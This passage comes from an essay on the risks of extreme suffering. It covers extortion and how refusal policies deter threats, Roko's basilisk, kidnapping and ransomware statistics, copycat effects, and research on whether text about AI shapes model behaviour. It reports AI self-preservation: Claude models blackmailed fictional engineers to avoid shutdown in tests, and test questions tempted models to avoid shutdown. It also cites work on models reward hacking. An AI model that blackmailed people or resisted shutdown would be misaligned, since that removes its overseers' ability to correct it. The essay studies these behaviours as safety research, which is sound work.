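and she leaves him alone. Then she reads an interview in which Bob describes how much he dreads losing his savings, and she raises her estimate to 0.4. The threat is now worth

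0.4 × 1,000 − 0.6 × 500 = +100

so she makes it. Had Bob used the interview to announce that he never pays, and had she believed him enough to put the chance at 0.1, the threat would have been worth −$350.

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann explains that a public promise never to give in can make a target more likely to refuse, because giving in would damage the target's credibility. A private decision to refuse doesn't put that credibility at risk, and it doesn't deter anyone.

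If publicizing a refusal also attracts new threateners, the refusal must achieve more to be worthwhile. Suppose ten people know how to threaten Bob. Each would demand $1,000 and carry out the threat if he refused. Their costs of carrying it out are evenly spaced from $0 to $1,000. If they all know that Bob pays with probability p, a threat is profitable on average for anyone whose cost is below 1,000p/(1 − p). At p = 0.3 the limit is $429, so about four of them threaten him and about three carry out the threat.

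Suppose publicity increases the number of potential threateners from ten to a hundred. On these assumptions, the expected number of threats carried out is the number of potential threateners multiplied by p, so Bob must cut his chance of paying from 30% to 3% to keep the expected number at three. If he cuts it only to 10%, he receives about eleven threats, and ten of them end in harm. For someone trying to prevent extreme suffering, those ten matter far more than the money Bob saves.

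Baumann considers whether several extortionists might compete for the same target, each making a larger threat than the last. The target can't satisfy them all, so some would probably carry out their threats. He tentatively thinks such contests would not work well, because a target facing many threateners has more reason to refuse them all.

### Why people who care about suffering may be attractive targets

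Baumann argues that extortion works best when carrying out the threat would hurt the target much more than it would hurt the threatener. Someone who believes that nothing could make up for extreme suffering will see a threat to cause it as almost infinitely bad, and may take even a doubtful threat seriously. For example, if Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and threatens to press a button that would hurt him as much as losing $10,000, paying is justified if there is at least a 10% chance that she would otherwise press it. If the button would hurt him as much as losing $1 million, a 0.1% chance is enough.

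Such a person is also hard to protect from threats. Bob can hide his money, but someone who cares about suffering wherever it occurs can't put every possible victim out of reach.

The risk also depends on how many others share the concern. If a threat would horrify many powerful people, they can punish whoever makes it, and the threatener may dislike the outcome too. People with unusual values have fewer allies. Baumann sees this as a weak argument for spreading one's values, but he adds that the more widely a value is held, the more likely extortionists are to target it instead of someone else's. He doesn't know which effect is larger. Campaigning against extortion itself avoids part of the problem, since people who object to all extortion will oppose a threat even if they don't care about its target.

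Keeping quiet about one's values also has a drawback. A surrogate goal works as a defence only if threateners aim at it, and they can't do that unless they know about it.

People who put s-risks first currently have little worth extorting, and a threatener could easily find richer targets. The danger would be greater if an AI that controlled large resources shared their priorities and others knew it.

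### Roko's basilisk

The best-known attempt to suppress an idea about threats took place on LessWrong, a community blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. In July 2010, a user called Roko described a hypothetical future AI that would punish people who knew it might exist but did not do enough to help create it. Reading the argument would supposedly put someone at risk, so it became known as a basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Roko was arguing against building such an AI, though some later accounts assumed the opposite.

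Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* reprints Yudkowsky's angry reply. He said he was removing the post because it might give people nightmares, as Roko said it already had in one case, and because thinking about such a blackmailer in enough detail might give it a reason to act. He banned the subject for several years. He later explained that he had never believed Roko's version but had feared that some unknown variant might work. Since he saw no benefit to anyone in hearing the idea, he thought even a small risk justified deleting the post.

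LessWrong's users broadly rejected the argument. By the time the AI exists, nothing it does can change what people did earlier, so punishing them would waste resources. This conclusion follows from causal decision theory, in which agents consider only what their choices will cause. Roko relied instead on a theory of Yudkowsky's in which an agent also considers how its choice is linked to the choices of others who can predict it. Such agents can keep promises that no longer benefit them, and they might seem able to carry out threats for the same reason.

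Yudkowsky thought the argument failed even on his own theory. The human and the AI would need to know each other's reasoning in great detail, and he wrote that nobody on Earth had that knowledge. The AI would also do better to let people believe in the punishment and then not carry it out. A sensible agent would also commit in advance to ignoring blackmail while still accepting deals that benefit both sides. Nobody has formally proved that theories like his resist blackmail, or shown that they give in to it.

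Someone can resist threats without refusing every time. Yudkowsky describes a game in which two people get nothing unless they agree on how to divide some money. If he thinks a fair share for the other player is $5 and that player insists on $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so they gain nothing by insisting. Bob could likewise pay Alice 30% of the time without making her threats profitable. The policy discourages only people who know about it, which is a reason to announce it.

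LessWrong's ban made the basilisk famous by drawing the interest of outside sites. For several years the main source on it was RationalWiki, whose editors had trouble following Roko's reasoning. LessWrong's users could not discuss the topic on their own site, so they had little chance to explain that most of them rejected the argument. By 2014 the basilisk had appeared in the webcomic *xkcd* and in *Slate*, and The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* later reported on its part in a celebrity romance. A critical wiki's article, *Roko's basilisk*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that removing the post was "a huge mistake".

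Roko's basilisk differs from ordinary extortion because the threatener does not exist yet, so the threat depends entirely on what the target knows. If the argument had been sound, the attention drawn by LessWrong's ban would have exposed far more people to the danger than the original post did. The actual harm was mainly distress to some readers and damage to LessWrong's reputation. The case shows that a conspicuous attempt to suppress an idea can fail badly, but not how often this happens, because successful attempts don't become famous.

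### Concessions to kidnappers

The United States has publicly refused to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers since March 1973. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) traces the policy to a siege in Khartoum, where members of Black September were holding two American diplomats. President Nixon told a press conference that his government would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard the news and hours later murdered both Americans and a Belgian official.

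Jenkins, who has studied hostage-taking for more than four decades, explains that a policy of refusal fails to deter kidnappers who don't know about it, don't believe it or don't care. Their disbelief may be reasonable, since the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon. Other kidnappers want attention more than money, and news coverage rewards them even if nobody pays.

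A refusal can also redirect a threat instead of preventing it. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the 1970s, guerrillas began kidnapping corporate executives, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

The best statistical evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping comes from *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016), which compares three groups of countries using a model that detects changes in the rate of kidnapping. From 2001 to 2013, kidnappers obtained concessions in about 10 to 11% of cases involving American or British hostages, compared with 24% for Canada and nine European countries that reportedly pay. The paper estimates that kidnappers' successes in this period led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the estimated increase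 is 26% to 57%. *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009) found that past concessions did more to encourage later kidnappings than violent endings or deaths did.

The effect of ransom payments is easy to miss in simple totals of victims. Horner (2016), in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, reports that Americans were still the most frequent victims after 2001, and that Sandler thinks even more would have been kidnapped if their government had paid.

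New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) uses a database of 1,185 Western hostages taken from 2001 onwards and reaches a different conclusion. The database lists 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons, with no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. Jenkins cites a West Point study that likewise found jihadist kidnappers mostly seized whoever was within reach. But New America's totals aren't adjusted for how many people from each country were living or travelling in dangerous places, and they can't show how many Americans kidnappers would have taken under another policy. Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusal deters it.

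Refusing to pay ransoms seems to make things worse for those already captured. According to New America, jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans. Hostility towards the United States probably explains part of the gap. Still, a country that refuses to pay may suffer fewer kidnappings but see a larger share of them end in death, which is the same trade-off Bob faces when he refuses to pay.

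All these studies measure concessions, and none separates their effect from the effect of people hearing about them. Some evidence suggests that what governments do matters more than what they announce. *Four Myths About Ransoms* cites a *New York Times* investigation that found European governments had helped al-Qaeda and its affiliates collect at least $125 million from kidnapping. Most of those governments denied paying, but kidnappers who had received a ransom would have known that the denial was false.

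Publicity about an individual victim can directly help the kidnapper. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US Government Will Not Pay Ransom* describes how kidnappers publicise their foreign captives so that voters will press European governments to pay. It also reports anecdotal evidence that kidnappers are less interested in Americans.

Preparation can also attract threats if it makes payment easier. *Kidnap Insurance and its Impact on Kidnapping Outcomes* models a kidnapping in which the kidnapper and the family know everything relevant about each other. In this model, the family should insure fully if this doesn't change the chance of kidnapping, but only partly if insurance makes kidnapping more likely. Teaching people that a threat is possible may therefore help the threatener if those people respond by setting money aside.

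For AI systems, a record of giving in may matter even more than it does for governments. A company may run many copies of one model, so a threatener who learned how one copy responded could predict the rest. A threatener with access to the model could test its responses privately instead of waiting for news of a payment. Other parts of the kidnapping evidence apply less well to AI. Many kidnappers take whoever is nearby and some mainly want attention, whereas an AI making threats might choose its targets carefully and not seek attention.

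### Ransomware and disclosure

Ransomware gangs lock a victim's computers or steal files, then demand money to restore access or keep the files private. The research firm Chainalysis tracks the gangs' income through cryptocurrency payments. It estimates that the share of victims who paid fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

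Claimed ransomware attacks rose by 50% in 2025. Poddar (2026), in *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses*, puts the total at nearly 8,000 "public leak events", in which gangs expose their victims online. The rise suggests that refusal alone does not determine the number of threats, since attacks should otherwise have become rarer.

Attacking has become cheaper, which may explain part of the rise. Poddar reports that the price of access to a victim on the dark web fell from $1,427 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, while the median payment rose by 368% to nearly $60,000. An attacker whose only expense is $439 per victim for access could break even if just 0.7% of victims paid $60,000. Real gangs have other expenses and some attacks fail, but the margin is wide enough that a sharp fall in payments need not discourage them. Their total income hardly changed. The Record's *Ransomware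 payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* puts it at about $820 million for 2025, compared with $892 million for 2024. Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments.

The attack count may also exaggerate the increase. If gangs mainly expose victims who refuse to pay, 100 break-ins would produce about 36 leaks at the 2024 payment rate and 71 at the 2025 rate, so the number of leaks could almost double without any increase in break-ins.

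When a ransomware gang leaks a victim's data, it punishes the victim and shows future victims that it carries out its threats, so this kind of publicity strengthens the gang. Publicity can also help victims prepare. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that Chainalysis attributes the fall in payments partly to better incident response and closer scrutiny by regulators.

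The effect of disclosure on its own is harder to judge. A company that has to report every attack can warn others, and it has less reason to pay for silence. But if a report reveals a large payment, other gangs learn whom to attack next. The national and global totals don't separate these effects. A better test would compare companies that have to report attacks with similar companies that don't, and would distinguish reports of an attack from reports of a payment.

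Among these human examples, ransomware is probably the closest to threats between AI systems, because attackers can reach many targets through computers and carry out threats at little cost. This low cost brings the break-even probability close to zero, so even a well-publicised policy of refusal may fail to deter them unless targets hardly ever pay or can make attacks more expensive.

### When an announced threat becomes credible

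People give up nothing by announcing a refusal or a counterthreat, so it is not obvious why anyone should believe them. *Credible Threats*, a working draft by Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), tested whether such announcements change behaviour. Its 294 participants played 20 rounds of a bargaining game, with a new partner each round.

In one version, the first player could share, which gave her $7 and the second player $13, or she could grab. If she grabbed, the second player could accept $3 and let her have $17, or punish her by leaving both with nothing. A second player who cares only about money would never punish, so a threat to punish should not be credible. The researchers varied the payoffs so that punishing cost the second player between $1 and $5. In half of the 16 sessions, second players could send a message before the first player made her final decision.

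First players shared in 58% of games when messages were possible and 41% when they weren't. In the simpler of two forms of the game, they shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% after any other message. When they grabbed instead, second players who had made a threat punished them 43% of the time, and those who had written something else did so 18% of the time.

Dufwenberg and his co-authors explain this through anger. They measure frustration, F, as the payoff a player expected minus the best payoff still available. A second player who expected $13 and can now get at most $3 has a frustration of 10. He values an outcome at his own payoff minus θ × F × the other player's payoff, where θ measures how strongly frustration makes him want to hurt her. Accepting the $3 leaves her with $17, so he values it at 3 − θ × 10 × 17, while he values punishing her at zero. He punishes if θ is greater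 than 3/170, or about 0.018. If he had expected the grab, he would feel no frustration and would take the $3. A player's threat can therefore be credible because he expects it to work and will be angry if it fails.

The higher rate of sharing is good evidence that messages can deter grabbing, since the researchers controlled which sessions allowed them. The difference in punishment is harder to interpret because players chose their own messages, and those already inclined to punish may have been the ones who made threats. Overall, second players punished about 30% of grabs whether or not they could send messages.

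These threats are more like Bob's warning that he will retaliate than like Alice's demand for money. They support the idea that targets can protect themselves by announcing in advance that they will resist, even if nobody has paid or refused anything yet. But the same process might strengthen an extortionist, who could come to expect payment and grow angry when the target refuses. Publicity that leads extortionists to expect success could then make them more likely both to make threats and to carry them out.

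An AI may have nothing like anger to make it keep its word. A language model might imitate the pattern because it learned from human writing, but the experiment involved only people. An AI that announces it will never give in to threats may have to let potential threateners inspect its code or past decisions before they believe it.

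## Whether describing worst cases makes them more likely

A detailed description of a terrible outcome can do harm even if nobody uses it to make a threat. A cruel reader may decide to cause the outcome, and an AI trained on the description may learn to behave like any AI it depicts. Other readers may find it so upsetting that they avoid the subject from then on.

### People who copy what they read

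The best-known case is an al-Qaeda email from April 1999, which a journalist found on a computer he had bought in Kabul. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* quotes Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, telling its military chief that they "only became aware of" biological weapons "when the enemy drew our attention to them". He meant that Western officials kept saying in public how easy such weapons were to make. In November 1997, for example, the US defence secretary had held up a bag of sugar on television to show how small an amount of anthrax could devastate Washington.

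George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, thought instead that al-Qaeda became interested after the Aum Shinrikyo cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Qaeda also had a committee for weapons of mass destruction from the early 1990s, so the warnings probably steered an ambition it already had. The programme made little progress. It started with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, its first scientist failed to obtain a dangerous strain, and the group abandoned its laboratory when the United States and its allies invaded Afghanistan in 2001.

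*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives an older example. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that those powers must consider the weapons useful and developed its own. People may also act on a dangerous idea through carelessness rather than cruelty. An essay on biological risks by Crawford, Adamson and Ladish describes how New Zealand refused to approve a rabbit virus for pest control in 1997. Someone released it anyway, and the authorities believe that farmers smuggled it in.

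All these cases are anecdotes. They show that people sometimes take an idea from those who warn against it, but not how often this happens or whether they would soon have thought of it themselves.

In 1982 someone put cyanide in capsules of Tylenol, a common painkiller, in the Chicago area and killed seven people. Over the next month the US Food and Drug Administration received reports of about 270 suspected cases of product tampering and judged about 36 of them to be genuine. Worried shoppers notice and report more, so the number of reports is weak evidence of imitation. The genuine cases make imitation likely, but without a comparable count from an ordinary month, nobody can tell how many of them the news caused.

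Research on suicide comes closer to measuring an effect. In 2020 Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled 31 studies in the *BMJ*. They found that suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. When reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. They did not detect a change after general reporting about suicide. In earlier work, Niederkrotenthaler had found fewer suicides after stories about people who came through a suicidal crisis. None of these studies is an experiment, but the pattern suggests that what the person in a story does matters more than whether the story mentions suicide.

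The evidence on mass shootings is weaker. Sherry Towers and colleagues estimated in 2015 that each mass killing with firearms in the United States led to at least 0.3 more, with the raised risk lasting about 13 days. If each additional killing leads to others at the same rate, the total is 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4, for each original killing. But Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek examined American mass killings from 2006 to 2013 and found no more clustering than chance would produce.

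The measured imitation effects all follow real acts that one person could repeat with easily available means. An s-risk has never happened, and causing one would take resources that no one who admires cruelty today has. An imitator would have to be someone like a future dictator with advanced technology who remembered the idea or came across it again.

Lewis and colleagues suggest that if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, publishing an easily discovered idea gives them little, since they have probably found it already. If they are many and unsophisticated, most of them may not think of even an obvious idea on their own. Anyone able to cause suffering on an astronomical scale would be sophisticated, which weakens the case for silence about simple ideas. The case is stronger for ideas that took a specialist years to work out. Crawford and colleagues point out that researchers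 who look for biological threats probably outnumber the people who want to use them, and are often more creative. The same could be true of the small field that studies worst cases.

### AI systems that learn from text about AI

A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it from the internet, in a stage called pretraining. If much of that text shows AIs lying to people and seizing power, a model later told to act as an AI may behave like the AIs it describes. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

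Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text and then 50 billion tokens of longer, better material. The models differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on the ordinary text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. Two more were trained on the ordinary text with about 1% invented documents added, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. One of these models got documents in which AIs misbehaved, and the other got documents in which they behaved well.

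The team then asked the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one of which was misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The team used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
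|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The extra stories of misbehaviour had surprisingly little effect. Although each matching question had on average 2,780 documents about a similar situation, misaligned choices rose by only 6 percentage points on those questions and did not rise on the held-back ones. Random guessing would produce misaligned choices 50% of the time, so even a rate of 51% does not indicate a general tendency towards misbehaviour.

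Filtering out discussion of AI improved the answers to both kinds of question, which gives more reason for concern. This is the best evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models behave worse. However, the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion as well as hostile discussion, so the result does not show which kind made the models behave worse.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and preferring good answers to bad ones. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs still made misaligned choices only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour now did better than the one trained without them. The team suggests that a model with a clear concept of bad behaviour may be easier to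 train out of it. But when they added such stories only near the end of initial training, the harm remained after the further training. They did only one run of each kind, so some of the smaller differences may be luck.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a similar test on a model about the size of its o4-mini. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant, one copy of the model got about 340 million tokens of Tice's good stories, another got the same amount of bad ones, and a third got neither. The researchers then trained all three to reason through math and coding problems, without safety training, which might have hidden the effect.

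On Tice's questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. That order did not hold in more realistic conversations, where the copy with bad stories usually behaved about as well as the copy with good ones, and both did at least as well as the copy with neither. The bad stories produced better behaviour than the good ones on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, but worse behaviour on a test that tempted the model to blackmail someone. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly when they had to carry out tasks by themselves. OpenAI suggests that training a model on text about alignment failures of any kind may make the issue more prominent to it, so that it learns good behaviour faster.

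### The blackmail dispute

Two months later Anthropic seemed to announce the opposite. In tests, its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. The company wrote on X that the "original source of the behavior was internet text that portrays AI as evil", as reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*. Leistner (2026) has an equally firm headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*.

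*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the research behind the announcement, is more careful. It argues that Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so it didn't adequately cover situations where the model had to act by itself. It suggests that Claude therefore treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do, which it had "most likely" learned from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as though its good conduct belonged to the character it had learned to play.

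They also showed that training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories involved blackmail. In a separate test, the benefit of training on such documents survived later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. But nobody removed the depictions of evil AIs from the training text to see whether the blackmail stopped, and the new training could have helped even if those depictions weren't the cause. Training on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises users on ethical dilemmas reduced the misbehaviour to roughly zero, so developers can apparently fix this problem without anyone changing what the internet contains.

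Anthropic's result may differ from OpenAI's because of the documents used. Anthropic's documents explained a character and its reasons at length, whereas Tice and colleagues wrote theirs around particular choices. The two companies also used different models and different later training, so neither result refutes the other.

### How easily later training overrides the text

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how well such lessons last in models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a dispatching job in which an AI chooses which crew to send on a trading voyage. They trained one copy of the largest model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both copies on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice.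 In tests where the motives conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the more profitable option 92% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the experiment but changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour the opposite motive. The first copy now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose profit 46% of the time. When asked about the charter in conversation, the first copy still endorsed it about as often as before.

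A few later examples of the right behaviour might undo much of the effect of training an AI on dark stories. This is mostly good news for people who fear that such stories will corrupt AI, but bad news for those who hope uplifting stories will keep it safe, since later examples might undo their effect too. However, when the later examples fitted both motives, the earlier documents almost entirely determined the outcome. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values depending on the documents they were trained on first.

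The text should therefore matter most in situations that later training does not cover, though even there its influence may be partial. When Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's rules out of the later examples, the largest model followed those rules 53% of the time if its earlier training had included text about them and 19% if it had not. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

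### Text about extreme suffering

These experiments tested deception, power-seeking, blackmail and trade, and none used text about extreme suffering. The closest work is *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which concerns animals rather than descriptions of worst cases. Any claim about whether essays on s-risks make AI more cruel is therefore an extrapolation.

One reason to doubt that writing about s-risks makes them more likely is that there is so little of it. Suppose everything ever written about s-risks came to 10 million words, or roughly 13 million tokens. That would be about 1/400 of what Tice and colleagues added to get a rise of 6 points, and the leading models train on far more text than theirs, which would dilute it further. A small amount of text can still have an effect, since Kutasov and colleagues got a clear improvement from 14 million tokens of stories. But unlike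 essays scattered across the web, those stories were written for that purpose and given to the model after pretraining, when new material has more influence.

The argument for caution is that later training may not cover extreme situations. Developers have many examples of an AI declining to lie, but probably few or none of an AI that controls a planet's resources and has a grudge. In such a situation, the model might fall back on text from its earlier training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports a related worry from the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger that the problem could become far worse once models think of themselves as superhuman, because people write such dark things about superhuman AI.

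The AI behavior that a text describes probably matters too. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, early work by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, found that documents that merely discussed Claude's tendency to cheat on its training tasks could raise or lower how often a model did so. *Consider keeping your threat models private* draws the lesson that publishing a description of how AI might go wrong could make that failure more likely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that developers filter out "AI doom" text, and warns that this may reduce the model's general ability.

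Filtering may not be necessary, though. Many of Tice's stories of good AI behavior include a harmful option that the AI considers and rejects. The stories as a whole reduced misaligned choices much more than removing the subject did. Similarly, in the studies of suicide reporting, stories of people who came through a crisis were associated with fewer deaths. A writer who has to describe an AI that could torture people might do less harm, and perhaps some good, by also describing why it refuses.

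### Distress and discouragement

Descriptions of worst cases can harm readers even if no malicious person or AI acts on them. Yudkowsky gave nightmares as one of his reasons for deleting Roko's post. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), Magnus Vinding says one reason people look away from extreme suffering is that thinking about it hurts. He also urges those who work on it to look after their own health so that they can keep going for decades.

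No published survey appears to measure how often reading about s-risks causes lasting distress or makes people leave the field. The available testimony comes largely from people who stayed, who presumably cope best. The field is so small that even a few departures would matter.

In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled studies of frightening messages, mostly about health, with more than 27,000 participants in total. The messages moved attitudes and behaviour moderately in the intended direction, and the team identified no circumstances in which they backfired. They worked better when they also told people what they could do. These findings may not fully apply to s-risks, because the studies did not test messages about torture on a cosmic scale, and people who have just learned about s-risks can do very little right away, whereas a warning about smoking can advise people to quit.

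People may also turn away because they find the subject ridiculous. Crawford and colleagues use the term "idea inoculation" for cases where someone first meets a bad version of a good idea, dismisses it, and then keeps dismissing better versions. A lurid account of future torment could lead people to dismiss the whole subject of s-risks this way, and the officials and AI researchers whose help the field needs might be the first to stop listening. The essay's examples of this effect are invented, so it remains a plausible guess.

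Distress and ridicule both come mainly from vivid detail. A writer can explain that conflict between AI systems might cause enormous suffering without describing any victims. But readers of such an abstract account may agree that the suffering would be terrible and then forget about it.

### What silence costs

News of the Tylenol murders may have inspired imitators, but it also led to the sealed packages that now protect almost every medicine. American regulators required such packaging within weeks. If the authorities had kept the method secret to prevent imitation, shoppers would not have known to check their capsules, and manufacturers would have had less reason to pay for seals.

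Crawford and colleagues describe how silence about hazardous topics can be dangerous in biology. If well-meaning people avoid discussing a certain attack while others plan it, nobody has a defence ready. Discussion can also stop dangerous work by people who mean no harm. In the early 1970s, a graduate student mentioned that her laboratory might use a virus to put bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. A scientist who heard of the plan reminded her supervisor that the virus causes tumours in small animals, a danger the laboratory had not fully considered.

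Withholding an idea also achieves little when it is already famous. Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", about a computer that keeps the last humans alive in order to torment them, came out in 1967, and religious descriptions of hell are much older. Someone who wants to cause suffering doesn't need a research paper to learn that a powerful being could do it. But a serious researcher who singles out one scenario as especially dangerous still creates an attention hazard, because this gives that person a reason to take the scenario seriously that a novelist does not.

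Most published work on s-risks deals with causes and safeguards, and gives an attacker little help. A sadist who wants power gains nothing from knowing that polarisation is a risk factor or how a surrogate goal works. The exception is research on what makes AI models spiteful, which a malicious developer could also use.

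## Whether concern for digital minds would bring more of them into being

Essays on s-risks often encourage readers to care about the possible victims, and digital minds could become the most numerous of them. Campaigners hope this concern will protect digital minds, but it could also lead people to create more of them. A larger population may contain more suffering even if its average member is better off.

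### Why campaigners want to start early

In *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin doubt that any current AI system is conscious but think conscious ones could arrive soon. They cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who suggested in 2023 that it may be reasonable to give a 5–10% chance that large language models are conscious, and a chance of 25% or more that there will be digital minds within a decade.

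Software is easy to copy, so once a company can afford to run a few digital minds, their number could grow exponentially until computing power or another resource runs short. Electronic circuits also work much faster than neurons, so one mind might live through many lifetimes in a few hours. The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley, quoted by Mogensen and colleagues, warn that digital suffering "could quickly swamp" all the suffering in the history of biological life. Saad and Bradley think that even a few minds could suffer this much if they ran fast enough or could feel something worse than any animal can. Nobody can yet tell from the outside what a machine experiences, so its owners might never find out that it was suffering.

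As with factory farming, good intentions may not be enough to prevent this. Mogensen and colleagues fear that companies will copy, alter and delete digital minds like characters in a computer game. People might learn to treat a digital mind decently in conversation but ignore what happens during its training, which takes so much computing power that it could account for most of the mind's experience.

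In *Moral Circle Expansion*, Anthis (2021) summarises the response of the Sentience Institute, the American think tank he co-founded. He wants people to prioritise widening the moral circle until, ideally, it includes every sentient being, because an astronomical number of future beings could suffer if nobody gives them moral consideration. Tomasik likewise urges animal activists to ask how their work could make later generations more humane towards digital minds, which he thinks may eventually outnumber animals by many orders of magnitude.

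Advocates for digital minds would face less opposition if they started early. Companies that have never made money by deleting minds have little reason to fight a rule against it, but an industry that depended on the practice would fight hard. Early attitudes could also last unusually long if people build them into AI systems that later make decisions on their behalf.

### How many there could be, and how soon

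Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, collected forecasts from 67 people in February and March 2025. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as great as a typical human's.

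The median participant thought there was a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. The median probability of this happening was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad then asked participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system and would exist by 2040. On that assumption, the median forecast was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years.

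Participants disagreed about whether these minds would be happy. They rated the likely balance of welfare at 4.4 on average, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), and 20% expected it to be negative. A positive balance would not reassure people who give priority to preventing extreme suffering, because enough happy minds can make the balance positive no matter how much the others suffer.

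Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. The participants had no comparable event to base their forecasts on. The answers are therefore better evidence of what interested specialists believe than of when digital minds will arrive.

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates the number of AI systems that look like candidates for moral concern, leaving aside whether they are conscious. He looks for traits such as lasting goals, a stable personality, general intelligence and the ability to learn. He made one estimate by adding up likely uses, such as virtual friends and replacements for office workers, and another by projecting the supply of AI chips and estimating how many minds they could run.

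He concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of these systems by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though his 95% interval covers several orders of magnitude. If one cluster of chips ran a hundred virtual friends, he would count a hundred minds. The number of systems that can suffer could be far smaller than his total, or zero.

### How treatment can improve while suffering grows

A simple decomposition shows what a campaign would have to change:

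total suffering = number of minds × share that suffer × average intensity of their suffering

In this invented example, the campaign halves both the share of digital minds that suffer and the intensity of their suffering, but it also makes people comfortable creating such minds, so they create six times as many.

| | Without the campaign | With the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Number of minds | 1 billion | 6 billion |
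| Share that suffer | 20% | 10% |
| Intensity | 10 | 5 |
| Average suffering per mind | 2 | 0.5 |
| Total suffering | 2 billion | 3 billion |

The average mind suffers 75% less, but total suffering rises by half. With these improvements, the campaign backfires if the number of minds more than quadruples. A classical utilitarian might still consider the campaign a great success, since the number of minds that don't suffer rises from 0.8 billion to 5.4 billion.

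Most of Shiller's interval comes from uncertainty about technology and markets, so its width is a poor guide to whether a quadrupling matters. Nobody has estimated how much of the eventual number of digital minds depends on moral concern. A campaigner would need to know how much concern changes the number of minds compared with how much it improves their treatment, and that depends on how the concern spreads and what people do about it.

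### Creating happy minds on purpose

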